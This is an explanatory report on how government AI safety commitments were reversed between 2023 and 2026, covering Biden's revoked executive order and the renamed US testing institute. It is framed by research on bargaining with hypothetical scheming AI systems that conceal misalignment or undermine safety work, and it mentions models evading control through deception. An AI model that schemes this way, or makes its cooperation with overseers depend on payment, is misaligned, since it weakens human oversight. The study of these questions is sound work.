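# Reversal of government AI safety commitments across changes of administration

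## What a government commitment on AI safety is, and why its duration matters

Since late 2023, governments have made a series of public commitments on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and the United Kingdom set up institutes to test advanced models, dozens of countries signed declarations at international summits, and the European Union and California passed laws. Several of these commitments lasted only a short time, and governments changed some of them without an election. President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and both testing institutes have been renamed.

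This record also bears on whether a promise to an AI system about something years away is more reliable when a state makes it.

The question comes from research on misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose aims differ from those its developers intended. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical system of this kind that is too weak to seize power and expects its developer to replace it with a more capable model, whose aims may differ from both its own and the developer's. With few good options, the system might accept payment, such as a donation to a foundation whose trustees act in its interest. In return, it would admit its misalignment, stop undermining safety research or report the security holes it has found. Its developers would then know about the problem before a more dangerous model arrived.

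The AI does its part now, but the researchers expect most of the money to stay in escrow until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side, and nobody knows when that will be. If the money never comes, the AI cannot sue, because it is not a legal person. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents keep their own promises, describes a related gap in which the law does not generally hold the agent responsible for a breach. An AI that expects humans to break the promise therefore has no reason to take the deal.

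A larger offer can make up for some doubt about whether it will be paid. If an AI values each unit of money equally, would settle for a guaranteed payment of 10, and thinks a promised payment has a one in four chance of arriving, the offer has to rise to 40. If the AI thinks there is no chance of payment, no offer is large enough. Redwood Research also points out that implausibly high offers may make the promiser less believable.

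According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, some deals with AI systems may need a government to secure broad and lasting compliance among humans, although greater government involvement seems infeasible for now. A state could make such a deal itself or guarantee that a company will keep its own. Whether that would add much depends on how well states keep promises over several years. The closest evidence available is their record on AI safety commitments to people and companies. This record probably overstates how reliably states would keep promises to an AI system, because companies, voters and allied governments can sue, vote or retaliate when a promise fails, and an AI system has no recognised way of doing any of these.

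### Credible commitments and time inconsistency

A commitment is a public promise to do or refrain from something, whether or not it is legally binding. It is credible if the other side has reason to believe it, because breaking it would be hard or damaging for whoever made it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a study of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the promiser will follow through, whatever their reasons. The two definitions can give different answers when the audience is gullible or badly informed. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a promise needs good reasons to believe it, which only the first definition requires.

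Promises often fail this test because of time inconsistency, which arises when a promise is worth making now but worth breaking once the other side has acted on it. adambrown.info's *Drazen*, a summary of Allan Drazen's textbook on political economy, gives the example of a professor who announces a final exam at the start of term and cancels it on the day. This suits everyone, because the students have already learned the material and the professor has no papers to mark. But it works only if the students don't expect it, and next year's class will have heard about the cancellation and have less reason to study.

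The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, brought the problem into the study of economic policy. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) describes one of their examples, a tax cut meant to encourage investment. Once firms have invested, the government can collect more revenue by withdrawing the tax cut. Its incentive to do so can arise even if it did not lie and has the same aims as its citizens, because the firms have already acted. According to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, the problem arises when later policymakers are able to go back on a commitment and also have a reason to do so.

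A deal with an AI has the same problem as the tax cut. Once the AI has confessed and handed over its list of security holes, the party that made the promise has what it wanted but still has to keep its side of the deal.

The two-part condition also suggests two kinds of remedy. Reputation, or the hope of further deals, weakens the motive to reverse a commitment, while law mainly limits the means. In monetary policy, several countries responded to Kydland and Prescott's work by passing laws that delegated decisions to independent central banks with price-stability objectives. The examples in the Nobel Prize account are New Zealand, Sweden, Great Britain and the euro area. But fixed rules leave less room to respond to unforeseen events, and AI policy has had plenty of those since 2023. A government that reverses an AI safety commitment may be acting sensibly on new information, but the reversal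 can still deprive someone who has already done their part of a bargain of what they were promised in return.

### Legal forms, from weakest to strongest

How easily a successor can undo a commitment depends first on its legal form. The table ranks seven forms by how hard they are to formally undo.

| Form | Who can undo it | By what act |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The speaker or any successor | A different speech, or inaction |
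| Joint declaration | Each signatory, for itself | Withdrawal, or simply ignoring the text |
| Voluntary agreement | Either side | Walking away |
| Executive order or ministerial decision | The president or minister who made it, or a successor; in some cases the legislature or a court | A new order or decision; a law or a judgment |
| Contract | Either party, at a price | Termination or breach, after which the other party may claim money |
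| Statute | The legislature; a court may strike it down | An amending or repealing law; a judgment |
| Constitutional rule | Whoever holds the power to amend the constitution | A formal amendment, which in the United States normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states |

Breaking a commitment in any of the first three forms risks little except reputation. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech the British minister for AI gave at Imperial College London in October 2026, did not by itself bind any later minister. A signed text may be no firmer. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'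 safety commitments*). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of any consequence for a company that falls short. Companies can apparently also choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains that no statute gives the president a general power to issue these orders, but the power is treated as an inherent part of the office. A valid order has the force of law until it is revoked, which any later president can do acting alone.

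Presidents routinely reverse their predecessors' executive orders, as the history of one minor order shows. The elder President Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, each within six weeks of taking office. A president cannot reverse a statute this way because the Constitution does not let one person repeal or amend it, as FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* notes, quoting the same research service. Agency rules fall between orders and statutes, since an agency can usually undo them only by going through a new rule-making procedure.

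An executive order can also deny enforceable rights to the people it affects. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for pre-release testing, in which a government body examines an AI model before the developer makes it public. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order makes all this subject to available funds. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer that plans its releases around the framework gains no claim from the order if the government drops the scheme.

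Contracts are hard to place in the ranking. Unlike many statutes, they give a named party a claim to compensation, so someone who cares more about compensation than about the policy surviving might rank them higher. How far courts will hold a government to its contracts is a large, separate question.

Most government bodies get their security from statute, but neither testing institute has had a statute of its own. In June 2026 a House panel advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the US institute into law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, the institute depends on executive decisions. Its British counterpart, whose directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), is a research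 organisation inside a government department.

### Kinds of reversal

The ranking covers only formal undoing, but a legislature can also keep a statute and vote no money for it, and officials can leave an order in force and do nothing. A reversal undoes a commitment in any of five ways. Revocation is an official act that cancels it. Redirection keeps the institution or the text but changes its purpose. Loss of funds leaves the commitment legally in force but removes the means to carry it out. Non-renewal happens when a commitment reaches its end date and nobody extends it. Failure to deliver covers promises that a government never carried out, or stopped carrying out without cancelling them.

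Revocations are dated and signed, which makes them easier to see and classify than other kinds of reversal, so any count of reversals will tend to overstate their share. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the US institute had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The institute still existed, and its situation could be redirection, failure to deliver or some of both, depending on what it does inside government.

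The political occasion for a reversal matters as well as the route. It may be a change of party, as when Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025 and Labour's Keir Starmer succeeded the Conservative Rishi Sunak in July 2024, or a change of leader within a party, as when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. The same leader may also have a change of mind. The White House's June fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits Trump with eliminating Biden's AI policies as soon as he returned to office. But it accompanied the order that set up the voluntary framework for early government access to models, which shows that a reversal can also increase oversight.

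Someone relying on a government's promise needs different protection in each of these cases. A new party may never have wanted the policy, while the government that made the promise may have sincerely wanted it and later found, as with the tax cut, that keeping it was no longer in its interest. Waiting for a friendly government to be re-elected helps only against a new party dropping the policy.

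Five questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a summit declaration and a budget cut:

1. What legal form did the commitment have?
2. How long did it last?
3. What act undid it?
4. What survived?
5. What did those who had relied on it receive?

Reliance, in the fifth question, means what someone does or gives up because they trusted a promise. That question best fits the situation of an AI system that has to do its part of a deal before it receives what it was promised.

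### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments endorse the Bletchley Declaration; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes |
| 21 May 2024 | AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| 5 July 2024 | Starmer becomes British prime minister |
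| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 11 February 2025 | Britain and the United States decline to sign the Paris summit declaration |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
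| July 2025 | Trump issues the AI Action Plan |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order directed against state AI laws |
| April 2026 | CAISI gains and loses a director within days |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 25 June 2026 | A House panel advances the bill to put CAISI into law |
| 20 July 2026 | Burnham becomes British prime minister |
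| 29 September 2026 | Trump and AI company heads sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities |
| Early October 2026 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| 12 October 2026 | The British government announces new measures against AI risks |
| 30 November 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute publishes its directors' letter to Burnham |

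## The US executive order on AI safety, signed in 2023 and revoked in 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. By then federal agencies had finished most of its one-off tasks, such as writing reports and guidelines, and much of that work outlasted the order. The order's main safety measure required AI developers to report to the government on an ongoing basis. The Commerce Department had not yet made this requirement a permanent regulation when Trump took office.

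### What developers had to report

An executive order directs federal agencies, so Biden could reach AI companies only through them. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. To meet the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, a central worry about misaligned AI. A model still met the definition if its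 developer added safeguards for ordinary users.

Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They had to disclose who owned the model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy, and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and explain what they had done in response. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, this requirement covered any tests a company had run on a few listed dangers, including biological weapons, the exploitation of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

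Companies only had to disclose information. They did not need approval to release a model, and at first they had nothing to report for a test they had not run. Even so, officials would learn who was training the largest models and what the developers had found in them, possibly well before the public did.

The order used computing power as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, companies had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) to train. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

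Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. This rule covered clusters in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that minimum would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, for a training run that reached the model threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent the same run would take 29 days. Officials could therefore have used the reports to identify who could train a reportable model within about a month, whether or not the owner planned to.

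### The Defense Production Act and the proposed rule

The power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. The act authorises the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can supply. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. Biden was directing officials to use a power that Congress had already granted, so a later president could withdraw the direction without Congress but would need a new statute to remove the power.

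The bureau had to explain why safety tests on chatbots and similar systems were a matter of defence production. In the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would come to depend on the largest models. It said the government therefore needed to know whether those models were available, reliable and secure against attack, and to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The argument works well for questions about training plans and cybersecurity, which resemble those in the bureau's other industrial surveys. It works less well for tests of whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, though the bureau could answer with its point about adversaries.

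The Institute for Law & AI read the public comments on the proposed rule and concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely. It expected the reporting requirements to stay unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

Commerce did this in two stages. On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind. The survey was a single round of questions, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a regulation to require regular reports. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below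 the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

The proposal also raised the networking speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower installations. The bureau thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them large and well resourced. It estimated the total burden on all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

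The comment period for the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of president. The bureau did not finish the rule in that time, and a public tracker of federal regulations still listed no final version in February 2026.

### The agencies' tasks and how many they finished

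The reporting duty takes up little of the order's text. Most of the rest assigns work to agencies, usually with deadlines of 45 to 365 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write guidelines for developing and red-teaming advanced models. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The White House science office had to draw up a framework for synthetic DNA sellers to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Other tasks covered labeling AI-generated content, hiring AI specialists, and the government's own use of AI.

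Researchers at Stanford University split the order into 150 requirements and tracked each one. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the White House listed all 21 requirements due within 90 days as complete, but the researchers could confirm only 11 from public evidence. They counted 19 of the 21 as either complete or showing substantive progress. At 180 days, they could confirm that 49 of 69 requirements were complete.

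The duty on developers illustrates why the counts differ. The White House marked it as implemented in January 2024 because Commerce had begun to use the Defense Production Act. Stanford HAI marked it "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply and partly because a continuing duty, unlike a report, is never complete. The Stanford researchers also noted pushback from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress.

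On the order's first anniversary, in October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". If its list resembled Stanford's, those actions made up at least two thirds of the order. The Stanford researchers last updated their assessments in June 2024, so the October figure relies on the government's own account. Neither count extends to the order's revocation in January 2025. The early deadlines still helped, because nearly all the work with a fixed date came due before the next president could stop it.

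### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Biden's AI order is 59th on its list of 78 items, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The entry gives only the order's number, date and title. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) sorts the list by subject, and the largest groups include diversity programmes, public health, climate policy and the organisation of the federal government.

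In the order's opening section, Trump justifies revoking all 78 items on the list by attacking the previous administration's policies on diversity, the border and climate. The section does not mention AI. To carry out the revocations, the order instructs agency heads to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also instructs the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything the government did under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate, but gives them no guidance specific to AI.

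Three days later Trump signed a second order, which dealt only with AI. The operative text of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* attribute the revocation to the order of 20 January. The second order is still often treated as the revocation, and its purpose section does describe it as revoking certain AI policies. The second order added a separate, more detailed review of what agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and a policy to judge those actions against.

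Trump directed three White House officials, his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser, to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. If an action conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American "AI dominance", the agency responsible was to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to do so. If that could not happen immediately, agencies were to grant all the exemptions that the existing rules allowed. A binding regulation could therefore remain in force during a lengthy repeal while agencies excused people from following it. These steps had to comply with applicable law, so an agency could not skip any procedure a statute required.

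### The reasons for revoking it and the reply

Executive Order 14179 gives two main reasons: that Biden's policies were barriers to American innovation, and that American AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The second complaint has some basis in the text of Biden's order. One of its eight principles committed the government to AI policies consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and it cited an earlier order on racial equity that Trump revoked on the same day as the AI order. People who disliked that agenda had reason to object to its place in technology policy. But the reporting duty did not depend on the equity principle, so Trump could have removed that principle and kept the duty.

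The claim that the order was a barrier to innovation is harder to judge. At most 15 companies had to report, and 330 hours of paperwork a year is very little for a firm that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Trump did not name a product or project that Biden's order had delayed in either of his own orders. The better argument is that a company that feared regulation could reasonably see the reports as groundwork for it. Biden had asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of models that could help make weapons. He had also told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

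Supporters of the order defended it before the election, when Republicans were already threatening to repeal it. Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out in Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) that agencies had spent a year working out how to update the government for AI. He argued that discarding that work and starting again would make no sense, whoever won. Axios added that most of the order would be in effect by the time a new administration took office.

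Carson was right about the work that the new administration could use, as the fate of the budget office's guidance shows. But his argument gives a new president no reason to keep an ongoing duty he never wanted. The setup costs of the reporting system were in the past, and its benefits lay in future reports. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* raised a different concern, that the revocation had put the direction of American policy in doubt while other countries were competing to write the rules. It also predicted that Trump would continue the parts of Biden's policy that dealt with competition against China.

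Trump later moved closer to one part of the revoked order. In June 2026, his Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models.

### What happened to each part

The revocation cancelled an instruction, so its effect on each measure depended on whether the measure needed that instruction to continue.

| Part of Biden's policy | Position on 20 January 2025 | What followed |
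|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and instructions to agencies | In force | Ended at once |
| Reports from AI developers | One survey sent, permanent rule proposed | Instruction ended at once; still no final rule in February 2026 |
| Budget office memoranda on agencies' own AI | In force | Replaced in April 2025, with much of the structure kept |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | In force | Left off the revocation list and put under separate review |
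| Final agency regulations | In force | Stayed until the agency changed them |
| Published reports and guidelines | Complete | Nothing to cancel, though no one had to follow them |

The revocation immediately ended everything that existed only in the text of the order. This included the secretary of commerce's duty to require reports from developers, any tasks that agencies had not finished, and the White House AI Council, a coordinating body to which Biden had named 28 senior officials. The proposed rule remained pending, because an agency's proposal stands until the agency withdraws or completes it, but the order that had called for it was gone. The bureau could prevent the reporting requirement from becoming permanent simply by leaving the rule unfinished.

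A parallel measure for cloud computing had a slightly firmer legal basis. Biden had told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a very large model. He relied on emergency powers and built on Executive Order 13984, which deals with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Trump had signed that order on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. He left it off his 2025 list of revoked orders, so it remained in place after Biden's instruction about training runs was revoked.

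Much of a policy can survive a change of government when the new government has its own use for it, as happened with two budget office memoranda on AI. The first, M-24-10, required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and apply safeguards wherever their use of AI could affect people's rights or safety. The second, M-24-18, covered how agencies buy AI. In January 2025, Trump ordered the budget office to revise both memoranda rather than cancelling them. Executive Order 14179 gave the office 60 days, until 24 March, and it issued two replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, on 3 April.

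The new memoranda put much more weight on fast adoption, but they kept the chief AI officers, the public inventories of how agencies use AI, and a set of minimum safeguards for risky uses, now labelled "high-impact" instead of "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". Part of the reason is probably that a statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, directs the budget office to give agencies guidance on AI. Trump could change that guidance, but he could not leave agencies without any. Agencies had also already taken significant steps towards organising their AI leadership, according to a Stanford HAI white paper of January 2025.

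Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not revoke Biden's national security memorandum on AI, a separate document that the order had required and that he issued in October 2024. Among other things, the memorandum served as a formal charter for the US institute. In Executive Order 14148, Trump told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. A president has to publish executive orders but can keep national security memoranda and decisions to rescind them secret, so someone who relied on a memorandum might not find out that it had been rescinded.

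Regulations that agencies had already completed were the best protected from the order's revocation. The Department of Health and Human Services had set transparency requirements for algorithms in certified health software, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had approved a rule on the use of AI in valuing homes. The White House counted both among the order's accomplishments, but their legal force came from statutes. To repeal such a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. The duty on AI developers would have had the same protection if the Bureau of Industry and Security had finished its rule in time, though a determined administration could still have repealed it within a year or two.

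Reports and guidelines that were already finished remained usable after the order was revoked. NIST had published guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, and the Treasury had reported on AI security in the financial sector. Companies could go on following these documents, but most were voluntary from the start, so what survived was mainly advice. The DNA screening framework was also finished, but it mattered because federal agencies were going to require researchers who received their grants to buy only from suppliers that followed it. That requirement was due to begin in 2025, after Biden had left office, and would take effect only if agencies were still willing to impose it.

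Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Trump did not include it in his first-day revocations and left it in place until July.

### No right enforceable against the United States

The last substantive clause of Executive Order 14110 states that the order creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural", that a court could enforce at law or in equity, so nobody can use it to sue parties including the United States, its agencies and its employees. Presidents attach this wording to most executive orders, and Trump used it in both of the orders that undid Biden's.

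A substantive right is a right to the thing promised, such as a safety test or a grant. A procedural right is a right to have the government follow certain steps, such as meeting a deadline or consulting the people affected. Claims at law usually seek money, while claims in equity ask a court to order someone to act or to stop acting. Together these terms cover nearly everything a person might ask a court for. Even while the order was in force, a safety group could not have sued Commerce under it for failing to collect a developer's test results. Once Trump revoked the order, nobody could use it to demand compensation or a notice period.

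Several groups had relied on the order. Agencies had hired more than 250 AI specialists in what the White House called a talent surge, and some of these specialists presumably gave up better-paid jobs. Suppliers of synthetic DNA had reason to invest in screening systems before the new grant conditions took effect. AI companies had assigned staff to answer the January 2024 survey, although many probably welcomed the end of the reporting duty. The order gave none of these groups a legal claim, so any protection they had came from other sources, such as civil service law for new government employees and contracts for suppliers.

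The clause does not take away rights that come from somewhere else, such as those of the companies that answered the January 2024 survey. These companies gave the government sensitive information about their models and security, and in return the government promised to keep it confidential. The promise outlived the order because it came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which prohibits disclosure unless the president determines that secrecy would be contrary to the national defence.

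An AI system that disclosed its own misalignment in return for a later payment would need the same kind of backing. If the payment were promised only in an executive order with the usual clause disclaiming enforceable rights, a trustee acting for the system could not enforce the promise even before a new president took office.

### How long executive orders last

On his first day, Trump revoked 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. Based on the date listed for each, the median order had been in force for 1,341 days, or about three years and eight months. Biden's AI order lasted a third as long. Nine of the 67 orders were even shorter-lived, and the shortest, on federal jobs for former AmeriCorps volunteers, lasted four days.

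These figures show less about the AI order than they seem to. All 67 orders ended on the same day, so their lifetimes depend entirely on when Biden signed them, and he signed 45 of them in 2021. If he had signed the AI order in his first month, it would have lasted nearly four years and still been revoked on that day. The share of orders revoked is a better guide to the risk. Biden signed 162 executive orders, and Trump revoked about two in five of them within hours of taking office. The risk was much higher for a policy that the incoming party had openly threatened to repeal.

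Some of the revoked orders had reversed earlier policies. Holland & Knight, for example, describes Executive Order 14018 as Biden's reversal of several actions from Trump's first term, mainly on labour policy and federal employees. The order on union notices had a similar history of reversals. Where the parties disagree, a commitment made by executive order is likely to last only as long as the party that made it holds the White House.

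A list of orders revoked at one handover cannot show how long executive orders generally last, because it omits the orders that the successor kept. In a 2017 study in the *American Journal of Political Science*, the political scientist Sharece Thrower modeled the survival of executive orders over time. She found that the risk of revocation depends both on political conditions when a president signs an order and on how those conditions later change. For Biden's AI order, conditions became unfavorable when the presidency passed to a party that had campaigned against it.

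Trump signed two orders on AI in his first term, one on American leadership in AI in 2019 and another on the government's use of AI in 2020. Biden did not revoke either when he took office, and both were still in force in December 2022, when Stanford HAI looked for evidence of compliance at more than 200 federal agencies. It described the results as "sobering" and found that agencies had implemented legally binding requirements weakly and inconsistently, leaving much of the work undone.

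## The US AI Safety Institute and its two changes of name

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, on 1 November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff kept testing models throughout, and by May 2026 they had agreements with five leading companies, up from two. The most damaging change came in June 2026, before the second renaming, when White House officials reportedly told the staff to stop publishing their results.

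### A unit inside NIST

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, announced the institute as the Bletchley summit opened in Britain. It placed the institute inside NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards and has little power to regulate companies. Congress passed no law to create the institute, but NIST already had duties on AI research and standards under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and Raimondo could set up a unit to carry them out.

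Trump could revoke Executive Order 14110 without abolishing the institute because Commerce Secretary Raimondo had created it by her own decision. The White House issued the order two days before the institute's announcement. The order assigned tasks to the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but did not mention an institute. Revoking it cancelled some of the staff's tasks but left Raimondo's decision in force. A later secretary could close or reshape the institute as easily as Raimondo had set it up.

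The institute started small, with an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's wiki-style profile *US AI Safety Institute*. The profile gives the same figure for its annual allocation in late 2026. A consortium of outside organisations, which had more than 280 members by December 2024, gave the institute access to expertise it could not afford to hire. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser in Biden's White House, became the first director in February 2024. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Kelly described a programme centred on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can tell it from human work.

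In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a voluntary memorandum of understanding with the institute. The memoranda gave its staff access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The two institutes published the results in November and December 2024, including how well the models performed on biological and cyber tasks.

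### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office. On 3 June Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This description of the institute was wrong, because its guidelines were voluntary and it could not order a company to do anything. But Lutnick had some reason to worry about what the guidelines might become, because the department's 2023 announcement had said that regulators could draw on them when writing and enforcing rules.

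The table compares Lutnick's list of tasks with the department's November 2023 announcement and Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, the institute's two main founding documents.

| Subject | Founding documents | Lutnick's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Test models for these risks | Focus on these "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
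| System autonomy | Test models for it | No mention | Dropped |
| Nuclear risks | Energy Department leads the testing | No mention, but work with Energy continues | Left to Energy |
| Discrimination by algorithms; privacy | Write technical guidance | No mention | Dropped |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Write technical guidance | No mention | Dropped |
| Testing agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Kept |
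| Users of the guidance | Developers and regulators | Industry, through voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| Rival countries' AI systems | No stated task | Compare them with American systems and look for backdoors | Added |
| Foreign governments | Work with allies on AI safety | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" | Redirected |

Most of the dropped subjects concern fairness and misinformation, which Trump had already attacked as ideology in his January 2025 order on AI. But system autonomy, a model's capacity to act without human direction, including to do harm on its own initiative, was also dropped. It was the item on the institute's list closest to the problem of misaligned AI. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden named cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy as risks for the institute to assess, and Lutnick named all of these except system autonomy.

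Lutnick did not rule out work on autonomy by omitting it, because he introduced his three risks with "such as". But he told the staff to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. In mid-2025, tests could more easily show that a model could help write malicious code than that it might escape its developer's control, so a cautious manager would have had reason to give autonomy low priority.

Lutnick asked for checks on "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems, and listed it beside backdoors and foreign influence. These new checks are meant to find something a hostile government or company put there on purpose. They can be mistaken for a replacement for misalignment testing, but they don't cover the same risk, because a misaligned model can behave just as deceptively even if its developers are friendly and never intended it.

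"Standards" in the new name referred to NIST's usual work of helping industry agree on voluntary ways to measure how secure a system is. "Innovation" referred to acting as industry's main contact in the government and defending American companies against regulation abroad. The contact role was only partly new, since Biden's memorandum had already made the institute the government's primary point of contact for developers who wanted their models tested. CAISI also stayed at NIST, as NIST's acting director told an advisory committee in a slide presentation a week later (Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*).

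Reactions to the new name were immediately divided. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that it marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group whose president had defended Biden's order the year before, welcomed CAISI's attention to security flaws and model evaluation. It worried mainly about whether Congress would give the body enough money and authority. On paper, Carvao was more accurate about public accountability, because the guidance for regulators and the work on discrimination were gone. The advocacy group's view better matched the testers' work over the following year.

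### What the staff went on doing

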